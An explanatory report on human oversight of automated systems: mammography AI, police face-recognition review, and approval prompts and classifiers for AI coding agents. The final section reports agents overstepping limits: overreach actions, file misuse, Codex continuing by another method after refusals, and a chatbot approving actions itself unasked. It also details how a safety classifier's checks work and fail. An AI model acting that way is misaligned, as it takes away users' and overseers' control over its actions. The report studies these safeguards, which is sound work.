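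When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 19.8% of the time, compared with 24.8% for the moderately experienced and 45.5% for the most experienced. In MASAI, by contrast, radiologists overruled most of the AI's strongest warnings.

One likely reason is that the AI in the study by Dratsch and colleagues supplied a complete answer in the form the radiologist had to give, so agreeing took no work. A mark on an image makes checking easier by showing where to look, but the radiologist still has to decide whether the spot is cancer.

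The laboratory participants had also learned to trust the AI after it made ten correct suggestions in a row. In MASAI, only one in 14 scans with the highest score led to a cancer diagnosis, so the radiologists had regular practice at rejecting the AI's suggestions. They were also treating real patients and could refer a difficult scan to a meeting.

Readers' experience explains less about why they follow wrong AI findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers did not change. But that experiment had only nine readers, and in the mammography experiment even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time.

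The measures also differ. A radiologist who chooses the neighbouring BI-RADS category is marked wrong in the laboratory but might order the same tests in practice. More importantly, Dratsch and colleagues looked separately at cases where the AI was wrong, whereas the screening results combine all cases. An AI that is usually right can improve the overall results even if radiologists accept most of its mistakes, so the two sets of findings may not conflict.

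PRAIM contains a hint of this. Among scans the AI had tagged "normal", radiologists using the AI software found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 (20 in 154,891), while those using other software found 0.23 per 1,000 (25 in 107,164). Radiologists may have looked less carefully at scans with a "normal" tag and missed cancers they would otherwise have seen. But the gap could also be due to chance, since there were only 45 cancers, or to differences between the groups, which the comparison didn't adjust for. The radiologists using AI also recalled slightly more of these women, which wouldn't be expected if they were simply looking less carefully.

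### What the threshold contributed

MASAI can't separate the effect of its threshold from the AI's other effects. The AI group had fewer second readings than the group with ordinary double reading, but its radiologists also saw risk scores and marks and were told to recall the top 1%. The scores and marks may account for all the extra cancers found, while the threshold may have only saved work and perhaps even caused a few cancers to be missed. A third group with the same scores, marks and instruction, but two radiologists for every scan, would have shown the effect of having fewer second readings.

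In PRAIM, the safety net used an AI score to decide when to alert radiologists to reconsider a "normal" verdict, and it marked where on the scan to look. Showing some radiologists the alert without the mark would show how much of the benefit came from being told to look again. Showing the same number of alerts on randomly chosen "normal" verdicts would test how much the AI's choice of scans mattered, though few of the randomly chosen scans would contain a cancer.

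The effect of a threshold also depends on the model that produces the scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a model on Norwegian mammograms. Of the cancers found at screening, 87.1% scored 10 with the older version and 93.5% with the newer one, so the same cut-off would give second readers a different set of cases. Vara's developers updated their models three times during PRAIM. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a British trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, where the new data differed enough from the old that the threshold needed recalibrating.

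Changing only the threshold gives a cleaner comparison. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes how British radiologists used an AI as an additional reader. At the setting they used, workload rose by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. The researchers calculated that at another setting the increases would have been 4% and 9.3%, and the AI would have found one cancer fewer. But radiologists never used that setting, so the calculation can't show whether they would have responded differently to fewer prompts. PRAIM likewise doesn't show how radiologists would respond to more prompts. They changed their verdict after nearly half of the prompts from its safety net. If the safety net covered 3% of scans instead of 1.5%, they would see many more prompts, with a smaller share of cancers among them, and might change their verdict after a smaller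 share of them.

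## Police face matching and the rule of two reviewers

When police search for a face, the software suggests matches before anyone has formed a view, whereas radiologists in the German breast-screening study gave their verdict first and saw any conflicting AI result afterwards. To run a search, an officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software compares it with a *gallery* of known faces, such as arrest or driving-licence photos, and returns the most similar ones. Someone then decides whether any of them is the right person, and a wrong decision can put an innocent person in jail.

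### A similarity score is not a probability

Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells face-matching software called Rekognition. According to AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, a guide to the version current in October 2024, the software gives each pair of images a similarity score from 0 to 100. The customer, not the software, decides whether the two images show the same person, by setting a threshold for the score, looking at the faces, or both.

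A score of 99 does not mean a 99% chance that two images show the same person. That chance also depends on how many faces the software searched and whether the gallery includes the person police are looking for. Another AWS guide, *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*, blurs this distinction by describing the score as a measure of how likely a match is, though it adds that even 99% similarity doesn't guarantee one.

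Suppose the software wrongly matches one in every million pairs of different people. A search of a gallery of 10 million faces makes 10 million comparisons, so it produces about 10 false candidates. For the table below, suppose also that the culprit has an even chance of being in the gallery, that the software always finds a culprit who is there, and that an officer picks one candidate at random.

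| Faces in the gallery | Expected false candidates | Chance that the chosen candidate is the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1 million | 1 | 39% |
| 10 million | 10 | 5% |

All three rows use the same software and threshold. No single calibration of these scores works for every customer, because the probability corresponding to a given score changes with the gallery.

Good software achieves a false match rate close to one in a million. In a test that AWS reports, the laboratory iBeta divided people into six groups by skin tone and gender and set the threshold at 95. In the worst group, the software wrongly matched about 1.2 in every million pairs. At that rate, a search of a gallery of 10 million would return about 12 false candidates. The test used sharp, well-lit photos, but stills from security cameras are often blurry and poorly lit.

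### The dispute over Amazon's 80% setting

In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, used Amazon's face recognition software, Rekognition, to search 25,000 arrest photos for the face of every member of Congress. Snow (2018), in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, reported that the software wrongly matched 28 of them to other people. The ACLU used the default settings, and the test cost $12.33.

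Congress had 535 members, so the test involved about 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 misidentified members matched only one photo, the software made about two false matches per million comparisons. Even so, one search in 19 pointed to the wrong person. At the same rate per comparison, each search of a gallery of 10 million photos would produce about 21 false candidates.

Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. They were therefore roughly two and a half times as likely as other members to be falsely matched, but 28 false matches are too few to measure the ratio precisely.

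Amazon objected to the test's use of the default 80% threshold, which it called the wrong setting for public safety in a blog post quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). Amazon's own advice to police was not entirely consistent. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes a spokesperson recommending at least 95%, while the AWS manager Matt Wood recommended 99%. Amazon also repeated the test on a larger dataset and reported that the misidentification rate fell to zero. That result doesn't show how many correct matches a 99% threshold would miss, which matters to an investigator with a poor picture of the right person.

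The ACLU replied that Amazon's own website showed an 80% score in an example of verifying a user's identity by face. This was a fair point about defaults, because a police department that installed the software and changed nothing would have searched at 80%, whatever Amazon recommended elsewhere. If Amazon thought 80% was unsafe for police, it could have made them choose a threshold before their first search.

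AWS now bars police from using Rekognition's face matching in criminal investigations, under a moratorium described in its 2024 guide. Its other guide still recommends a 99% threshold for law enforcement, and only to narrow down the candidates for human review. The 2024 guide also advises customers to find their own threshold by testing on labelled pairs of images like the ones they will use. But police also use other companies' software, and some face-search systems return a fixed number of faces, so the reviewer gets a full list even when the right person isn't in the gallery.

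### How well people check the candidates

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists of this kind. Software that the Australian Passport Office used to detect fraud searched more than a million passport photos and returned the eight most similar to an applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say the applicant was not there. The researchers put an older photo of the applicant in half of the lists.

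| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% without finding anyone. The passport staff averaged eight years in the job, but those with longer service were no more accurate. Accuracy ranged from 20% to 85% among individual passport officers, including the examiners, so an organisation might gain more from testing its reviewers than from relying on their experience. The examiners overlooked the applicant about as often as the other groups did, but they less often picked a wrong face, the error that leads to an innocent person in a police search.

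White and colleagues suggest that a large gallery also makes the reviewer's task harder. Software that can search a million faces will find strangers who look very much like the person in the picture, so a bigger gallery produces more false candidates and more convincing ones. The threshold and the human check can therefore fail on the same faces, because the false candidates that score high enough to reach a reviewer are also the most likely to fool one.

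The passport test was easier than police work in some ways and harder in others. Its photos met strict quality standards, but the photos in each adult pair were taken almost ten years apart on average. The applicant was also present in half of the lists, whereas real fraud is rare, and White and colleagues expect people to miss more matches when they seldom see one.

### What the software's verdict does to the reviewer

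Participants in the passport test saw a list but no verdict. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested the effect of showing a verdict beside the faces. They analysed answers from 343 volunteers, who compared 12 difficult pairs of photos. Some volunteers saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people" and were told that the label came from a computer or from another person. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the rest, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

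| Label | Different people wrongly judged the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before they called two faces a match, but did not make them worse at telling faces apart. A "same person" label lowered that standard, so volunteers accepted more true matches and more false ones.

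The label's supposed source made almost no difference to its effect. Switching the label from "different" to "same" raised false matches by 8.7 percentage points when volunteers thought it came from a computer and by 8.3 points when they thought it came from a person. Yet 18% of volunteers said they did not trust other people to identify someone, while 8% said they did not trust computers to do so. A second reviewer who sees a colleague's verdict could therefore be swayed about as much as one who sees the software's.

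A mostly accurate system can still help people match faces. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged whether pairs of faces matched, saw the verdict of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. According to the published counts, they switched from a wrong answer to a right one 1,513 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 138 times.

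But people using the system did worse than it would have done alone, and they were poor at catching its mistakes. When it was wrong, people whose first answer was a guess switched to its answer 33% of the time, while those who had been definite switched 6.7% of the time. A blurry still would probably leave more reviewers guessing, which is when they are most likely to follow the software.

Replacing the verdict with a similarity score may change this only slightly. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, 2024) found that people were equally accurate with either one. With only the verdict, they were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

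Confidence scores can also mislead people. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a picture of a robber alongside three candidates, who were all presumably innocent and had been randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated a candidate's resemblance to the robber at 4.21 when the score was 98 and 3.20 when it was 84.

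The scores did not affect whom people accused. Among those who named someone, about a third chose the man with each score. More worryingly, 74% of participants named one of the three innocent men when they could have answered "none of them". In a second task, people also read a random detail about each candidate. Of those who accused someone, 51% chose the man with a record of similar crimes, 26% chose the man who had supposedly been in prison at the time, and 23% chose the man who had served in the military.

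These participants had no training, and most did badly on an attention check. Real users may not be much better prepared. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report that found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

### Arrests based on a lead

Many police forces tell officers to treat a face match only as a lead. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Hill reported in the New York Times article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) that the state police had searched for a match to a face in the shop's security video and sent Detroit police a report with Williams's driving-licence photo. The report was marked as an investigative lead, not a positive identification or grounds for arrest. Detectives then put the photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security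 contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. She picked Williams, and police held him for 30 hours.

The second opinion the detectives got before the arrest was a poor test of the first. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor compared his photo with her memory of the same video. Anyone the software selected could easily have looked like the man to her.

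Police in Missouri arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault. He spent 17 months in jail and needed two years to clear his name, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reported that a detective had searched with a blurry image of a partly covered face, even though the policy governing the software barred decisions based only on its results. The victim, who had a brain injury and remembered little of the attack, later picked Gatlin from a set of photos.

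A similar sequence led to an arrest in New York in April 2025. Police ran a face search, a victim picked Trevis Williams from the photos they showed her, and he spent more than two days in jail. The New York Times reported in August that he was about eight inches taller than the man she had described. The face search had not influenced this evidence, which correctly suggested that Williams was the wrong man.

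The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine wrongful US arrests linked to face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Nobody can turn that count into a failure rate, because the total number of searches is unknown. The government report cited by Stewart and Kukucka found that untrained users at seven US agencies had run nearly 60,000. The number of wrongful arrests is also uncertain, because a suspect may never learn that police used the software or may be unable to prove innocence. When a reviewer correctly rejects a false candidate, there is usually no news report or lawsuit, so case reports can't show how often reviewers catch false matches.

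Detroit changed its rules in 2024 to settle Robert Williams's lawsuit. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face search or a photo line-up that directly follows one. They need other evidence linking the person to the crime.

### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act provides a different safeguard by requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output.

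When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, Article 14 also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify and confirm the identification before an organisation acts on it. The rule does not cover software that only checks whether someone is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks.

In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the two-person rule does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The people most likely to lose their liberty after a false match may therefore go without a second reviewer.

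The rule does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some systems, including remote biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028 for the rest.

Article 14 does not define "separately" or state whether the second person may see the similarity score or the first person's decision. An explanatory passage in the Act suggests that recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Those logs would show that two people had pressed "confirm", but not that the second had judged the match independently.

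### Whether the second reviewer is independent

The results from Howard and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much a second reviewer reduces errors. When the software wrongly labels a candidate "same person", one reviewer confirms the false match 25% of the time. If two reviewers see the label and their errors are otherwise independent, both confirm it 6.3% of the time (0.25 × 0.25). If the second reviewer sees no label, both confirm it 4.8% of the time (0.25 × 0.19). Hiding the label from the second reviewer would therefore remove about a quarter of the errors that remain with two reviewers.

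The larger problem is that the two reviewers look at the same faces. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 45% of the half of false candidates who are close lookalikes, and 5% of the other half. The average is still 25%, but both reviewers now confirm 10.3% of false candidates, even if neither knows what the other decided. Howard and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this pattern. People matched faces better in pairs than alone, but the improvement was smaller than independent errors would have produced.

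A second reviewer who sees the same score is therefore only partly independent of the first. Two reviewers still stop more false matches than one in this estimate, but they also reject more true ones. If each recognises a true match 72% of the time, as the volunteers did with a "same person" label, both confirm it only 52% of the time. Trained examiners should make fewer of both kinds of error, but a police force might still resist the rule because of the true matches it would lose. It should measure how its own reviewers perform before deciding.

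Stewart and Kukucka recommend that a qualified colleague verify each match without knowing the first reviewer's decision. They also recommend hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates, because in an earlier experiment fingerprint examiners more often declared a match with whichever print was listed first. Reviewers who need the score could see it after recording a first decision, and the system could log any later change.

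They also suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who had already died. A police force could then count how often its reviewers wrongly confirm one of these faces, first alone and then in pairs. If pairs made almost as many of these errors as individuals, the force would know that the second reviewer was preventing few of them.

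## Approval prompts in AI coding tools

A *coding agent* is an AI system that writes and tests software by editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer. Before running a command, the agent may show a *permission prompt*, which displays the command and lets the user approve or refuse it. A command can delete files, send data to outsiders or change a live website, so the prompt may be the last chance to prevent such damage.

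AI coding tools ask for approval based on the type of action, not on low confidence. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared six tools and found that they mostly sort actions by fixed rules. By default, Claude Code asks before it changes a file in the user's project, while Codex doesn't. Both also check commands against long lists of patterns. Evidence from these prompts therefore shows how confirmation works when no confidence threshold decides which actions need approval and most prompts are for harmless actions.

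### One dangerous command among many routine ones

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), published by Claude Code's maker, Anthropic, reports a direct test of whether people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer.

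Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to a *classifier*, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block each action. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

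About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared. If it did not, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Habituation is still a likely explanation, given how people respond to repeated hospital alerts and browser warnings, and a falling catch rate makes each additional prompt less useful.

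With this many testers, chance is unlikely to have moved the overall rate by more than about two percentage points. The study's design raises larger doubts. Anthropic commissioned the study and published it to explain why it was replacing manual approval. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a destructive command would not have damaged anything they cared about, and some may have assumed that it could do no harm. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked during the study.

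The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how programmers protect their own work. It is better evidence that people can approve a clearly dangerous command after a run of routine ones, even when they know someone is watching.

### Why people reject plans but approve commands

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. As with override rates for hospital alerts, neither figure proves carelessness, because most of the commands may have been harmless.

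Claude Code can also present a plan for its proposed work, and users reject 39% of these plans. A rejection doesn't prove that the user caught an error, since they may have preferred another approach, remembered a missing requirement or changed their mind about the task.

Plans are also easier to judge than permission prompts. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, and the user knows what the work is for. A permission prompt interrupts the work with a technical command whose effects may be invisible. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. Reading the prompt more carefully would help little, because it doesn't show that code. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the tool requested approval for a dense script of several commands.

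Zhong and colleagues also analysed 290 public reports in which coding agents misused files or had a weakness that would let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 of the 105, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt contained too little information for users to make an informed decision (some reports involved both). Like the wrongful arrests linked to face searches, these reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

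By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. The 97% approval rate excludes the actions these users had exempted, so an organisation that counted only answered prompts would miss this loss of oversight.

### Code review over seven months

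Programmers also check an agent's work after it has finished. On the code-sharing site GitHub, an agent can submit a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that someone normally reviews before it joins the main code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from AI agents between January and July 2025. They divided each person's reviews, in order, into ten equal groups, then combined the matching groups across all reviewers, covering 11,429 reviews in total.

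| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points while comments fell by 22%. Yu and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews and found that 52% of reviewers had become more approving, 28% had become less approving, and the rest had not changed.

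They consider habituation the best explanation. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient overall. The typical AI pull request did not get smaller either. Approval also followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which is evidence against a general improvement in the agents.

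Better code could still account for part of the rise. Developers updated all four main agents during 2025, and reviewers should approve more code if more of it is good. Reviewers who have worked with an agent for months may also get better code from it because they have learned which tasks to give it and how to describe them.

Yu and colleagues argue that the fall in comments suggests less effort, because reviewers who had only gained justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. But comments measure the problems reviewers raise, not how carefully they read. Someone who reads every line of a sound change may write nothing. Either better code or less careful review would therefore lead to fewer comments and more approvals.

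Response times don't show whether the rising approval was justified or a result of habituation. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that could be time in a queue. The study lacks a measure of the code's quality, such as the number of bugs found later in approved changes. The rising approval would look justified if the bug rate stayed the same or fell, while habituation would be more likely if it rose.

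### What practitioners say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. One-third said they had become less careful over time.

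About 77% of the practitioners said they checked more carefully when the agent wanted to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. In effect, these users set their own threshold for careful reading, based on risk and surprise. This works only if they notice the risky request among the routine ones, which most of Anthropic's testers failed to do. These figures are also self-reported, and people may not remember the prompts they approved without thinking.

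Two-thirds of respondents were also less likely to approve a request that did not match what they had asked for. An agent's confidence score might not reveal this mismatch. The agent could be highly confident, and correct, that a command will delete a folder, even though the user never wanted it deleted. A threshold for agents would therefore need one score for whether the action will work and another for whether the user wants it.

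Refusing a command doesn't always stop what the user objected to. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but continued using a different method. The interviewee could not tell whether the new method was consistent with the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let users specify whether they are refusing one command or a whole approach.

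They also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing. If a tool learned from those clicks and stopped asking, it would be treating hasty approvals as lasting permission.

### When people write the rules themselves

A user could instead decide in advance what the agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and similar tasks. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond what the user had requested. For example, the assistant might buy an airport lounge pass or read private messages.

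One group approved or refused each action. In the second, an AI model had decided beforehand which actions needed a prompt. People in the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| Who decided when to ask | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
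|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; every action had a prompt | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. The difference from the group that saw every prompt was statistically significant, but the difference from the AI-model group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added more people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

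The rules settled few decisions in advance, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. This postponed the decision until they were busy with something else, and they often approved the action when prompted. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

This group accepted 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. They may have approved more because writing the rules made them feel protected, but the experiment did not test that explanation. Not every approval was a mistake. Even in the group with the most prompts, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome.

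The group with the AI model comes closest to a test of selective prompting. Its prompts covered all 7 overreach actions and only 3 others, so 70% of them concerned overreach, compared with 39% when every action had a prompt. Selective prompts spared each person eight decisions but did not noticeably help them block overreach. The share they blocked was about six percentage points lower than when every action had a prompt, a difference small enough to be chance.

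The whole study took about 11 minutes on average, so it can't show whether selective prompts preserve attention over weeks of use. The short session may also help explain why people who saw every prompt blocked 60% of overreach, while Anthropic's testers blocked 14% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants also had more reason to keep checking, because they read plain descriptions of each action and more than a third of the actions were overreach.

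### Fewer prompts, reserved for consequential actions

Proposed fixes for permission prompts include showing fewer of them, giving the decision to an automated check, and requiring more thought from the user. Showing fewer prompts most directly addresses habituation. If a tool asks only about actions that could cause serious or permanent harm, a larger share of its prompts will deserve attention.

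*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human approval requirements to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and relaxing them as an agent proves reliable. Evidence of reliability must come from a source other than the approvals, since users may approve requests without reading them.

Zhong and colleagues built a version of this idea called YoloFS, which keeps an agent's file changes separate from the user's real files until the user has reviewed them together. During the work, it prompts the user only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as they did without it, with fewer interruptions. In another 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents found and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject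 the changes in the other 3.

Reviewing file changes at the end of a session reduces the number of prompts and better informs the user, who sees which files a command changed instead of guessing what it will do. But users can come to approve a long list of changes out of habit, as may have happened with code review. The method also covers only files, so it can't hold back an email or a payment for later review.

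Commercial products have offered less choice. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval while working as of April 2026. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June, of which only Codex was a coding agent. Users generally had to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they had little control over. Codex let users turn its AI reviewer on or off, but only for all tools at once. The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting but sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user. Users could not always choose to get prompts for deletions and an automated check for everything else.

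### An automated check in place of the click

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in an October update it announced an extension to most Claude apps. In this mode, Claude can read files and edit those in the project without a further check. Most other actions go to a classifier, which blocks those it labels as both dangerous and outside what the user authorised.

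The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to influence the classifier to approve an action. This gives the classifier some independence from the agent, similar to hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second in a face search.

The check has two stages. The first is quick and is instructed to block when in doubt, and the second, slower stage reconsiders whatever the first blocked. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

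| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The automated check therefore also has a threshold, and a stricter one stops more dangerous actions but blocks more harmless ones. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The quick stage alone would stop about nine of them, along with about 850 harmless actions. Both stages would stop about eight, along with 40 harmless ones. Anthropic accepted roughly one more missed dangerous action to avoid about 800 needless blocks.

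Those blocks disrupt work less than they would with a human reviewer, because the agent can usually try a safer method without interrupting anyone. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the tool returns to manual approval.

The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The cases also include only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so they exclude any harm that nobody noticed. Outside tests have also found that automated permission checks let some dangerous actions through, particularly when attackers design the test or the user's instructions are ambiguous.

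In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as consent. For example, a request to clean up a pull request does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. These misses support the best argument for keeping a person involved, which is that the user has information the model lacks. Wang and colleagues point out that a short instruction such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user wants, and that no model can recover information the user never supplied. That information protects users only if they read the approval prompt.

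Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The comparison is suggestive at best, because an AI model graded the sessions and users who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The safety system may also flag a different share of sessions in each mode, so the percentages may not reflect the risk of an ordinary session.

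Whether an automated check should replace manual approval depends on how carefully the person reviews commands. A check that catches 83% of dangerous commands would make someone who catches 14% much safer, but it would leave someone who reads every command and catches nearly all the dangerous ones worse off. Anthropic acknowledges this and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

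### Steps that demand reasoning

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that tools should help people become better reviewers. They see tedious prompts as only part of the problem. In their account, an agent produces more material than a person can follow, so the person starts approving by habit. The person also does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the skill needed to spot mistakes. A more capable agent fails less often, which leaves the person less prepared when it does fail.

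Careless approvals could also make the agent worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of good work and train the agent on it, they may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval more likely.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures. A tool could ask users to record their own decision before they see the agent's, or ask at a high-stakes moment, "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have people regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant known errors and give reviewers who miss one a rest or retraining. Anthropic's vendor planted errors once per person, as a measurement. Repeating this over months would show whether a person's catch rate was falling. Mitchell and colleagues concede that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and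 that managers could misuse the results in performance reviews.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a long task. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because a tired reviewer may not read them and a wrong explanation can mislead.

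Their paper is a position paper with no new experiments. Existing experiments on cognitive forcing had mixed results, and the question about assumptions did not clearly outperform a plain click. A demanding question would also become less effective if it appeared a hundred times a day. Mitchell and colleagues reserve such questions for high-stakes moments, so their proposal depends on a rule or classifier to identify those moments.

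Counts from Anthropic's study suggest that a demanding confirmation step might be most useful after auto mode blocks an action, when Claude sometimes asks the user for permission to go ahead. The testers had approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If users answered these requests the same way, they would let through 85% of the dangerous commands the classifier had caught. They might well be more careful, since such requests are rarer than ordinary prompts and follow a block. An experiment could compare a plain "approve" button with a required reason at this point, and count how many dangerous commands users approve with each.
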